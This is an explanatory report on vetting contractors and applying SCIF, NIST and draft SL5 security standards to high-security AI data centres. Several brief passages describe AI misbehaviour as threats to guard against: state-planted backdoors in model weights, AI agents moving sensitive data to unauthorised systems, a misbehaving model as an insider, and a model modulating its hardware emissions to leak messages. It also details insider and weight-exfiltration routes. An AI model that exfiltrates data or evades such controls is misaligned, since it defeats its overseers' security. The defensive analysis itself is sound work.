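# Vetting Contractors and Setting Standards for High-Security AI Data Centres

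## What a high-security AI data centre is and who has to be trusted in it

A high-security AI data centre trains or runs advanced AI models and is designed to resist highly capable attackers, including states. From outside it may look like any other large data centre, with halls of racked processors, a heavy electricity supply, cooling plant and fibre links. But it has to withstand a foreign intelligence service that has singled it out and can spend years attacking it, not just the criminals and careless employees that an ordinary commercial site has to cope with.

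Nobody has yet built an AI data centre that meets the highest security level anyone has proposed. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* that companies could not yet reach the top of its five-level scale and would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so. Nevo, who was first author on that study, later proposed a national building programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo judges that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models (the most advanced of their time) and defend them against the priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo expects full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of dollars and doubts that anyone will build them without government support.

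Recent US documents on the subject use the term "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", following an order to federal agencies that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI, and old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The AI standards and testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also changed its name. It was first the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The US signals intelligence agency, NSA (2026), calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in a release of 20 October.

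### What there is to steal or break

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model with some computing power and knowledge of its architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which they may be able to work out from the weights. A thief does not have to gather the data, chips and methods needed to train a leading model, or pay for the training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The thief also escapes the owner's restrictions and monitoring, and the owner cannot undo the loss. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

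A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and their size helps the defender. At one megabit per second, two terabytes would take about six months to leave the building, so a site that physically caps its outbound link makes theft over the network very slow. The cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Research secrets are much less bulky than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. These sit in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give one away. The paper identifies 44 ways to get at them. Its main defence is compartmentalisation, which means splitting up the knowledge so that few people hold a complete piece of it. Vetting staff is awkward because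 many more researchers and engineers need to know how a model works than need to handle the file of weights, so more people could leak secrets.

RAND limited its 2024 study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, aims more broadly to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered the model, its training data or its code, and availability means that the system runs when its owner needs it. The draft also lists a model's inputs as assets, because an attacker can poison them, and its outputs, because an attacker can use them to train an imitation.

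Nevo's example of an integrity attack shows why companies may spend too little on preventing one. Suppose a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that it can trigger later, and saves it for a war. The company's profits do not suffer in peacetime, and the harm falls on everyone who has come to depend on the model.

Who needs watching also depends on which of these assets matters most. A cooling technician has little chance of copying terabytes of weights from a plant room but could well shut down the whole site.

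### The attackers, and RAND's five levels

RAND defines its Security Levels by the attacker that a system can stop:

- **SL1** can likely thwart amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- **SL2** can likely thwart most opportunistic attacks by professionals, who put in moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **SL3** can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees.
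- **SL4** can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 of them a year.
- **SL5** could plausibly thwart most of the few operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

RAND deliberately hedged by changing "likely" to "plausibly" for SL5. It interviewed about thirty security and AI specialists, who largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. A few thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore an informed judgement about what might work, and nobody has tested it on a finished site.

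Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation can also use a state's infrastructure and the access that the state has developed over decades. This access matters when hiring contractors because it could include a person already employed at a supplier. The attacker's budget is small next to the tens of billions that Nevo expects the defenders to spend on building.

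AI companies evidently take the threat of state espionage seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and cites the head of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that spies now target big technology companies the way they target countries. A June 2026 executive order also commits the US government to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026).

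### The people who touch the site

RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, and many of them require an insider or at least someone in the building. An attacker can bribe or blackmail an employee, place a candidate in a job, work through a vendor, or have someone leave a small device behind. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of the connected machine. Its specialists disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

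The security risk begins during construction. Concrete crews, electricians, welders and the people who install doors and shielding all work while the walls are open. One of them could hide a device in a cavity, or leave a gap in the shielding that an inspector would struggle to find later. Most of these workers will have left before any model weights arrive, but the device or gap would still be there.

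Power and cooling technicians come next. They install switchgear, backup batteries, chillers and the computers that control them, then return for years to service the equipment. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for the organisation to monitor and secure its full supply chain, explicitly including air conditioners.

When the accelerators (the specialised processors that do most AI work) arrive, engineers from the companies that make them come to install them, replace the ones that fail and update their built-in software. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. The products' security features therefore do not address attacks by someone who can handle the hardware.

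Once the site is running, the people there each day work for roughly three employers. The data-centre operator, often a different company from the one that owns the models, has technicians on the floor around the clock. Guards control the doors and cameras, and know the routines. The AI company has its own researchers and engineers, some of whom can access the model weights directly. Some of RAND's specialists insisted that the number of people with this access be cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

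Not all of these people need to be at the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues allow the protected network to extend to other buildings, such as an office in San Francisco, if they meet the same requirements. The people who use the network there must be trusted too. RAND would even have the company vet its investors at SL4.

The model itself is another possible insider. In its October release, the NSA warns of AI agents that move sensitive data to unauthorised systems without their user intending it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a distinct insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

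Many of the firms on this list are non-traditional contractors, meaning they have little or no history of classified government work. They may include regional electrical contractors, makers of liquid-cooling equipment and young AI companies. Such a firm may be excellent at its trade but have no employees who hold security clearances or know the government's security rules, and it may have foreign investors it has never had to explain.

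US law uses a similar-sounding term, "nontraditional defense contractor", with a different meaning. Under Title 10 of the US Code, it is broadly a firm that for at least a year has performed no Defense Department contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the cost accounting standards, the rules on how large contractors charge their costs to the government. The status can open simpler purchasing routes, but it neither depends on nor affects whether a firm may see classified information. A company with hundreds of cleared employees could qualify if it sells to the Pentagon on commercial terms.

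### Classified sites and private ones

Four terms from the government's system come up constantly, and they are easy to mix up.

A **personnel clearance** is a government decision, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information. A **facility clearance** is the equivalent decision about a company, not a building. **Accreditation** is an authority's formal decision that a particular room, building or computer system meets its requirements and may go into use. A **SCIF**, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building accredited to hold the most closely guarded intelligence. These decisions are separate, so an electrician can hold a personnel clearance while working for a company without a facility clearance, in an unaccredited building.

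All of these exist to protect classified information. As a rule, US officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. A company cannot give its own work this legal status, however valuable the work is.

When an intelligence agency hires a company to run a model on secret reports, the site holds classified information, and the government's clearance system applies to the company, its staff and the rooms they work in. Suppose the same building instead holds only the company's own unclassified model weights. These may be worth billions, and foreign spies may want them more than the reports, but the company cannot simply ask the government to clear its engineers or plumbers, because a clearance is permission to receive classified information. The company has to vet them itself, using records that a private employer may lawfully see.

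The same difference appears in the smaller rules. NIST's control catalogue, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, notes that organisations handling classified information must run an insider threat programme. Other organisations can choose to follow the same standards.

Proposals for private sites often borrow the government's methods, which can make these sites hard to distinguish from government-accredited ones. RAND's SL5 benchmark is protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the government's rules for SCIFs by replacing classified information with the company's protected information, clearances with the company's own sensitivity levels, and the accrediting authority with its chief security officer or site security manager. A site run this way might be very secure, but it would have no government accreditation,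 and working there would not give anyone a clearance.

Some sites will hold both classified government information and a company's own models. A company might, for example, keep a government customer's classified system in one hall and its own models in the next. A technician's clearance would then cover the customer's information, but the company would still decide whether the technician could access its weights. Nevo's proposed sites, which the government would own and private partners would help to run, could fall under either arrangement, depending on what they hold.

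The government can also extend clearance requirements to private work that needs none today. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that NSA is considering rules that could require security clearances for private AI work on cryptography and let the agency see the findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly paused such work. The decision would be the government's, and it would not give an AI company a general way to have its data-centre staff cleared.

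### Why the difficulties compound

Anyone building such a site has to solve vetting, standards and coordination more or less together. A company can hardly decide how closely to check an electrician until it knows which rooms, cables and control systems count as sensitive. Technical standards are meant to define this, but those written for AI sites are still drafts.

The lack of vetted people in turn weakens those drafts. Engineers who understand AI hardware often have not seen the intelligence on how states attack it. Nevo acknowledges that the government has kept some anti-tamper technology from industry because it is sensitive, and asks for quicker clearances so that key industry staff can read classified threat reporting. Without those clearances, part of the standard has to be written by people who cannot read the intelligence on the attacks it is meant to stop.

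Vetting contractors and setting standards both require coordination between agencies. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, but several agencies have a stake in the result. Nevo's plan for construction alone involves the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce as well as the intelligence agencies. Until a standard is finished, one agency has little basis for accepting a site that another has approved. If the agencies never agree on one, a builder could pass one agency's inspection and then face another's, while its workers wait through a second round of checks.

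Construction cannot easily wait for all this. Thiergart and colleagues wrote first about the measures with the longest lead times, because owners cannot add them at short notice. Builders have to install shielding as they put up the walls, and chip designers need years to build in new security features. A company that starts now must build to a draft, using crews the government may never clear, without the agencies' agreement to accept the building.

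## What existing security standards cover and what they leave out

Until the AI-specific drafts are finished, a design team has to choose among standards written for intelligence offices, federal computer systems, scientific supercomputers and commercial data centres, and will probably combine several.

Unless a private data centre will hold classified information, its owner, not a regulator, decides which security standards to meet, largely based on what its customers demand. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), data centres lack a critical-infrastructure designation under NSM-22, the presidential memorandum that triggers federal coordination and security standards for vital systems. No federal agency is therefore responsible for analysing new risks to them or leading the response to an attack.

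| Standard | Issued by | What it covers | Who checks | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 and its technical specifications | US Director of National Intelligence | The walls, doors, alarms, and sound and radio leakage of SCIFs | A government accrediting official | Covers the room and what crosses its boundary, not the design of a computing cluster |
| NIST SP 800-53, high baseline | NIST | Controls for federal systems whose failure would do severe harm | The agency responsible for the system; no one, if a private owner adopts it voluntarily | General controls, with no construction details |
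| FedRAMP High | The federal cloud approval programme | SP 800-53 controls for cloud services | Independent assessors and the government | Unclassified government data only |
| DoD Impact Level 6 | Defense Information Systems Agency | Cloud services for information up to Secret | The same agency | Excludes Top Secret |
| CNSSI 1253 | Committee on National Security Systems | How to select SP 800-53 controls for national security systems | The official who authorises the system | Selects controls but adds no building rules |
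| NIST SP 800-223 and SP 800-234 | NIST | Layout and controls for supercomputers | As for SP 800-53 | Written for scientific computing |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | International standards bodies ISO and IEC | How an organisation manages information security | Certification bodies | The organisation sets the scope |
| SOC 2 | American Institute of CPAs | A service provider's controls on security, availability, confidentiality and related matters | An accounting firm | Tests the provider's own controls, not resistance to a given attacker |
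| ANSI/TIA-942 | Telecommunications Industry Association | Mainly power, cooling and cabling | Independent certifiers | Ratings measure redundancy |

### Rules for rooms that hold intelligence

ICD 705, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), requires all US intelligence agencies to use the same physical and technical rules for these facilities (SCIFs). The construction details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), which anyone can read and build to.

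A company with no government sponsor can build a copy of a SCIF but cannot get it accredited. *ICS 705-1*, one of the directive's supporting standards, requires all SCIF planning to begin with sponsorship by an accrediting official. That official approves the design and the construction security plan, and later decides whether the finished room may open.

The official may accept a different construction method if it protects at least as well, but exceeding the standard requires a formal waiver, even when the risk seems to justify it. The waiver rule limits spending on ordinary secure offices, but a company that fears sabotage may want more protection than the standard provides.

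The requirements are also changing, and accounts of the change differ. *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), a law firm's briefing by Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, describes the largest update since 2010. The update calls for radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and for new TEMPEST measures, which protect against spying through the signals that equipment gives off. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore expect many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild, and say contractors will have four to five years to carry out their plans. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), a guest post by a Honeywell security manager, instead describes a January 2025 memorandum that requires every SCIF in the country to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a builder's guide, gives the compliance period as 2025 to 2027.

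None of these is an official text. A team working from the 2021 specifications should get the current requirements from an accrediting official before it orders any shielding. It should also allow time for accreditation, which Stolley and colleagues estimate takes 12 to 18 months by itself, and possibly longer as demand grows.

### One catalogue of controls, used in several ways

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, including rules for who may log in, what the system records and how the owner checks suppliers. The high baseline is a ready-made selection of these controls for systems whose failure would do severe or catastrophic harm. FedRAMP High applies a similar selection to cloud services that hold unclassified government data. CNSSI 1253 guides the choice of controls for national security systems, with separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Impact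 Level 6 is the Defense Department's category for cloud services that hold Secret information.

These standards therefore differ more in their customers and approval processes than in their approach to security. By law, NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve. Private organisations may use the guidelines voluntarily, so an AI company can adopt the whole high baseline for its own models, but no government official will certify the result.

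The controls are also general. One might require the owner to monitor traffic at the system's boundary but leave them to work out where that boundary is and what equipment can monitor it. The answers are familiar for an office network. Thiergart and colleagues consider most controls in the existing high-security baselines necessary for SL5, and plan to map Impact Level 6, FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253 to their own requirements, but they do not consider any of the three sufficient.

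NIST's two documents on high-performance computing, SP 800-223 and SP 800-234, come closer to covering an AI site. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, summarises both. SP 800-223 divides a supercomputer into four zones. Parallel jobs run in the computing zone, and the data storage zone holds very large datasets. Users log in and transfer data through the access zone, while administrators configure the machine from the management zone. SP 800-234 is an overlay, a document that adapts an existing catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system.

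The four zones are a sensible starting point for laying out the computing system. But compared with a supercomputer, an AI site packs accelerators more densely, its storage may exchange data and models with outside systems, and its access zone has to handle much more. The zones also don't cover the fence, the building or the cooling plant, so a builder has to protect those by other means.

### What commercial certificates show

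Suppliers to AI companies already meet the commercial standards in their contracts. Coalfire's *AI Governance*, marketing material from a security assessor, lists ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST control baselines among the requirements that leading AI firms may set for vendors. A certificate is useful evidence that a supplier manages security systematically, but it does not show that the supplier could keep out an intelligence service.

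According to the Telecommunications Industry Association's *Aligning the AI High Performance Computing infrastructure with the ANSI/TIA-942 Ratings*, the four TIA-942 ratings mainly describe how well a site keeps running. They are easy to mistake for security levels. A Rating 1 site has little or no spare equipment. At Rating 3, staff can repair any single item of power, cooling or cabling without stopping the computers, and at Rating 4 the site switches to its backups automatically after a fault. Backup equipment helps against accidents and some sabotage, but a spy could copy model weights from a Rating 4 site without causing any downtime.

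The Telecommunications Industry Association has a separate supply-chain standard, SCS 9001. The association's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* describes the standard's requirements for assessing suppliers, tracing components and developing software securely. The standard could help a team vet makers of switches or cooling controls that have no government background, though it does not replace a facility clearance.

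### Where the standards fail to fit AI training

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines the mismatch most directly. It surveys widely used standards to find where their assumptions about network layout, control points and visibility no longer hold. The survey includes SP 800-53, SP 800-171 (which protects sensitive unclassified information held by contractors), NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

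To keep the problem manageable, the Foundation considered a data centre with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models, and tried not to tie the analysis to any one maker's hardware. It expects other arrangements, including sites that run finished models for customers, to add complications. The list of gaps may therefore be incomplete for a company that plans to rent halls to several AI developers.

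The Foundation found that existing security standards work well in the settings they were written for and that many of their controls still apply. But none of the commonly used standards was designed for AI training, and the Foundation identified six main areas where this causes problems.

The accelerator network is the hardest to fix. Conventional defences concentrate on using firewalls to inspect traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but during training most of the important traffic runs between accelerators inside the building, which exchange partial results at very high speed. The accelerator network has no natural place to inspect these messages. Dividing a network into segments is a standard way to contain an intruder, but it is much less useful when thousands of chips must work as one machine.

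Management controllers create a different weakness. A server normally contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or change its firmware (built-in software) remotely. Together with the tools that assign jobs and manage the network, these controllers can reach almost everything in the cluster, so an attacker who takes over this management system may be able to spread from one machine to all of them.

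Accelerators, network cards and switches run their suppliers' firmware, which the data centre's owner has to trust. Few companies make the specialised parts, so a buyer has little power to demand better security.

Storage needs special care because it holds checkpoints, copies of a partly trained model saved so that a long run can restart after a fault. Stealing a checkpoint may give an attacker most of the value of the finished weights, and altering one could corrupt the training that follows. The Foundation judges that existing standards do not sufficiently cover access to checkpoints or their integrity.

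Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data. Even when they detect something suspicious, the operator has a strong reason to hesitate before isolating the affected machines, because doing so can halt an expensive training run. The Foundation found that data-centre standards rarely include adequate protection against electromagnetic and similar emanations unless the site is classified.

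For now, the Foundation advises owners to start from the SP 800-53 high baseline and record where accelerator and management networks need substitute controls. Owners should list weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and protect checkpoint storage like other highly privileged systems. The management network should have the strictest controls: isolation, tightly restricted access, vetted firmware suppliers and, where possible, monitoring. The Foundation also wants agreed names and response plans for incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, and these plans should allow for intruders who stay hidden for a long time. It prefers overlays on existing catalogues to an entirely new standard, and would extend the overlays that NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance are already developing.

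The study compares documents and does not test attacks on a working cluster, so it shows where the rules fit badly but not how much risk each gap creates. Some of the advice can only limit the damage. For example, an owner can document that an accelerator network has no inspection point, but may have to wait for new hardware to get one. The near-term recommendations also include no specific measure against emanations, so a builder has to turn to the SCIF rules for that.

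### Applying the SCIF rules to a liquid-cooled hall

Suppose a company wants to build a 100,000-square-foot hall of liquid-cooled racks to SCIF rules, on its own fenced campus in the United States.

The rules for a SCIF's enclosure are the easiest to apply to a data centre. Its walls must run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, and the floor, ceiling, doors and openings must give the same protection as the walls. The standard wall has three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound insulation between the studs, and stronger versions add steel mesh or plywood. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center accepts existing brick or concrete of equal strength, so a concrete hall may need little extra wall work.

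Alarm rules also carry over, with some interpretation. In a closed-storage SCIF, where staff lock classified material in approved containers when they are not using it, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes. In an open-storage SCIF, where the material stays out in the room, the limit is 5 minutes, or 15 if outer layers of security make it likely that an intruder will be detected before reaching the SCIF. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can count as such a layer if the accrediting official agrees. It can also mean that the builder does not need the stronger wall.

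Neither open nor closed storage exactly describes model weights spread across thousands of running processors. Open storage is the closer match because the cluster can't be locked in a safe each evening. A builder that cannot rely on outer layers of security would need guards close enough to cross a large campus in five minutes.

Even then, the alarms mostly detect people who enter without permission. The specifications require intrusion detection when a SCIF is unoccupied, but a large AI hall will often have technicians inside day and night. Door alarms still help, but they do nothing about an authorised technician who closes a coolant valve, and closing one could do serious damage well before a five-minute limit runs out.

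Costs start to rise with controlled penetrations. The specifications call for as few openings as possible, and for bars or grilles in vents and ducts larger than 96 square inches unless one side is under six inches. Liquid cooling carries heat through narrower channels than air cooling does, so the hall should need fewer large ducts, but it will have more pipes. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) treats all metal that crosses the boundary as a possible carrier of revealing signals. Its usual remedy for a metal pipe is a non-conductive joint just inside the wall, or a ground connection within six inches of the opening.

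A non-conductive joint is simple to fit in a conduit or a small pipe. Fitting one in a large, pressurised coolant main takes more engineering, and designers need to settle it before they order the pipework. Busbars, sensor cables and network links need similar attention, and someone has to check all these crossings again whenever the owner upgrades the racks.

Security and redundancy requirements conflict over how power enters the building. Under the SCIF rules, electrical services should preferably enter at a single point, because one opening is easier to protect than several. But a data centre that must survive equipment failures should have separate supplies, and the Defense Department's criteria call for two utilities that do not share a route when an operation needs redundancy. To meet both requirements, an AI hall would need the accrediting official to accept a second protected entry,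 or would have to bring separately routed supplies together at the wall, where one attack could cut both.

The criteria are also meant for conventional telecommunications and equipment rooms. They set a minimum telecommunications room size of 10 by 8 feet, allow larger equipment rooms for several classified networks, and state that computer equipment may produce up to five times the heat of an ordinary office. A hall full of AI accelerators is so far outside this range that the cooling advice is of little help to its designers.

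Radio shielding could become the largest extra expense. Under the 2021 specifications, a government TEMPEST specialist decides whether a SCIF needs it. The Defense Department forbids shielded enclosures and other potentially costly measures without the accrediting official's approval. It normally requires sites on US military bases only to separate classified from unclassified equipment, but sites elsewhere may need more. A private campus can reduce the need for shielding by placing the data hall far from the fence, since signals weaken with distance.

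If the hall does need shielding, "SCIF-grade" is too vague a specification. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, compares the foil barrier in the ICD 705 specifications with NSA 94-106, a separate shielding standard that the public cannot obtain. Installers place the foil between layers of plasterboard and then drive screws through it, which weakens the shield. NSA 94-106 calls for shielding on all six sides, with special doors, filters and pipe openings, and can require a reduction of 100 decibels at 10 gigahertz, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The comparison may predate the 2025 changes, but the warning still holds that when a project cites both standards, a contractor can price the work to one and be obliged to meet the other.

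Shielding a whole hall to the stricter standard would require an unbroken barrier, including at every door, cable and coolant line. Thiergart and colleagues instead propose shielding only the racks that handle the most sensitive models. This reduces the space to be shielded, but coolant connections must pass through the barrier in many more places.

The basic building cost seems less of an obstacle. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, or $35 million to $100 million for this hall. That range covers SCIFs in general, so a heavily shielded, liquid-cooled hall could cost much more. Even several times as much would be a small fraction of the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo expects a full-scale site to cost. The owner may worry more about delays and the difficulty of servicing equipment through a sealed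 boundary than about the cost of construction.

Some rules, such as the sound standard, serve no purpose inside the hall. The standard is meant to stop people outside from accidentally overhearing classified conversations. At the normal level of protection, a listener outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Nobody needs to hold sensitive discussions between rows of noisy machines, so the owner could designate the hall a non-discussion area and keep sound protection for offices and control rooms, where people might reveal research secrets in conversation. The 2021 sound rules are not designed to stop deliberate technical interception. A team worried that the machines' sounds or vibrations might reveal information would have to treat that as a TEMPEST matter. Stolley and colleagues report that the 2025 update now does this.

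The separation of classified and unclassified equipment has no obvious counterpart in an AI data centre either. Government designers separate "red" systems, which handle unencrypted classified information, from "black" systems, which don't. In an AI rack, the processor that holds the weights may sit beside a management controller, a leak detector and a pump sensor, all wired to networks that carry no weights. The owner has to decide whether each of these devices belongs on the red side, and that decision will determine who may service it.

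The ban on cameras inside the secure perimeter may make an AI hall less safe. It prevents cameras from recording secret papers or screens, but footage of a processor rack would reveal little, and the owner may badly want a record of what a visiting technician did to the rack.

The SCIF rules are least suited to preventing sabotage. The Defense Department advises designers to keep utilities and general support spaces outside the secure area. This helps protect secrets, because maintenance workers then have less reason to go in. But a training run depends on its chillers, pumps and switchgear as much as on its processors, so an attacker in a plant room next door could shut down a hall that satisfies the rules. Thiergart and colleagues would choose different parts of ICD 705 depending on whether the owner fears only theft or also sabotage, and they suggest that SL5 may need an updated version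 of the directive.

### Do classified cloud regions already solve the problem?

Amazon and Microsoft already run cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) that the US government has accredited for Secret and Top Secret work. A sceptic can reasonably ask why new rules are needed, since these companies evidently know how to build secure halls, hire cleared staff and run computing services disconnected from the public internet.

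Other work supports part of this argument. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that companies apply existing research and standards to the technical requirements of an AI data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that owners could already use proven technology to build secure sites for running trained models, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

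Size is becoming a weaker reason to treat frontier AI data centres differently from classified government ones. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. The classified share is smaller, because GovCloud handles sensitive unclassified work. OpenAI and its partners planned about 1.2 gigawatts for one campus in Abilene, Texas, so Amazon's whole government expansion, spread over several regions, would be about as large as one frontier site.

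How people use the site matters more than its electricity supply. Researchers training frontier models keep changing the code, trying new methods and moving huge checkpoints, and the company eventually wants to take the finished model out and sell access to it. RAND's limits on software changes and connectivity would obstruct much of this. A cloud region that safely runs an approved model for an intelligence agency does not show that a company could develop the next model under the same conditions.

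Another company cannot copy the approval either, because approval requires a sponsoring agency. The sceptic still has a good technical argument. If cloud companies install large AI clusters in classified regions, their accrediting officials must already be deciding how to treat accelerator networks, management controllers and coolant pipes. Those decisions could be the best available guide for other builders, who can use them only if the government releases them.

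IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls for NIST to develop a dedicated AI data-centre security standard with other agencies, while the Foundation for American Innovation would create one by adding overlays to existing standards. In practice, these proposals differ less than they first appear to. Either way, classified cloud regions are good evidence that builders can reuse existing requirements for walls, alarms and staff procedures, but much weaker evidence that a private company can apply the same rules to a cluster whose software changes every day.

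## The standards now being drafted for AI data centres

A security standard is of little use to a builder unless other people will accept a building that meets it. The standard therefore needs an issuer whose authority they recognise, requirements specific enough to test, qualified assessors, someone entitled to accredit the result, and a contract or law that obliges the owner to comply. The SCIF rules have all five. The Director of National Intelligence issues them, and they set figures such as a five-minute alarm response. Government specialists check the work, an accrediting official approves the room, and agencies require that approval before a company may keep their intelligence there.

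The standards for AI data centres are still well short of this. Thiergart and colleagues have published a detailed draft for SL5, and Guo and Tomlinson have published a more general one for NIST. Congress has ordered the Defense Department to write an AI security framework that will bind some of its contractors. It has also ordered the NSA to publish guidance on protecting AI from foreign states.

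| | Author | Testable requirements | Assessor | Who accredits | What requires it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft, version 0.1 | A non-profit with industry and government advisers | Some, with several key figures left blank | None named | The company's own security chief or site security manager | Nothing |
| NIST SP 800-239, initial draft | The federal standards body | None yet | None | No one | Nothing; use is voluntary |
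| Defense Department framework | The Secretary of Defense, under a statute | None public so far | Perhaps those of an existing contractor programme, now paused | Undecided | Defense contracts, once the department changes its rules |
| NSA guidance | The NSA, under a statute | None public so far | None | No one | Nothing |

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026, a year after its founding. Security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators took part. The acknowledgements list senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former NSA cybersecurity director, who do not necessarily endorse the contents. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the task force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the aim as letting US AI companies switch to SL5 within three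 to six months of deciding to.

The main user Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This explains some of the draft's more drastic choices, such as a network that no customer can reach.

The SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 because high-security organisations already use that catalogue, so they can easily adopt additions to it and quickly see what SL5 adds. Each entry reproduces a NIST control word for word, fills in some of the blanks that NIST leaves to the organisation, and usually adds guidance. For instance, NIST's control on entrance vestibules lets the organisation decide where to put them, and the SL5 entry specifies one at every entrance to and exit from the protected zone.

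The overlay is also deliberately incomplete. It covers only measures that owners cannot add at short notice, such as construction, hardware purchases and building up a security organisation, and leaves the existing high-security baselines to later versions. A site could therefore meet every entry in version 0.1 and still fall well short of SL5.

The protected network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It contains **weight enclaves**, smaller isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models and the machines that need direct access to their weights. Training, fine-tuning, running and researching the internal workings of these models all take place in an enclave. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may open an interactive programming session.

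This arrangement partly solves a problem that classified cloud regions do not, which is how to protect a cluster whose software changes every day. Researchers, and AI models acting as researchers, can try out new code in confined environments on the wider protected network, and only finished code moves into the enclave. But a frontier training run needs the weights, so any change to its code has to wait for testing and signing. The draft gives no estimate of this delay and includes no design for selling access to a protected model, which a company would have to do from outside this network.

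Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues let each owner set the limit. A two-terabyte model would take about six months to steal at one megabit per second, so an owner who wants the theft to take at least five years has to cap the outbound link at about 100 kilobits per second. That allows the whole company roughly 2,000 words of uncompressed text a second. One AI agent can write dozens of words a second, so a few dozen agents working at once could fill the link.

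The draft suggests ways to work within such a cap, including removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and combining results before they leave. The approach assumes that a model's weights are much larger than its useful output. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size could steal them in fifteen months instead of five years, so an owner has to calculate the cap from the smallest usable copy.

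Data too large for the link must travel on encrypted physical media. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. This conflicts with how some companies now train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft connecting data centres in different places with dedicated fibre so that they can train together in near real time. The best alternative in the SL5 draft, which the draft calls speculative, is a form of training in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical media.

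Other links between protected buildings are allowed if they pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, connected in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Any enclave traffic that leaves the protected zone must also run through hardened or alarmed conduit, even when encrypted. The SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

Under the draft, racks that process the protected models need shielded enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The surrounding zone also needs radio shielding, but not to this level. The shielding guards against spies picking up stray signals, and Thiergart and colleagues also consider that an advanced model might vary its own hardware's emissions to send messages out. They have not decided whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels, and a lower figure could make servicing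 and cooling connections much easier.

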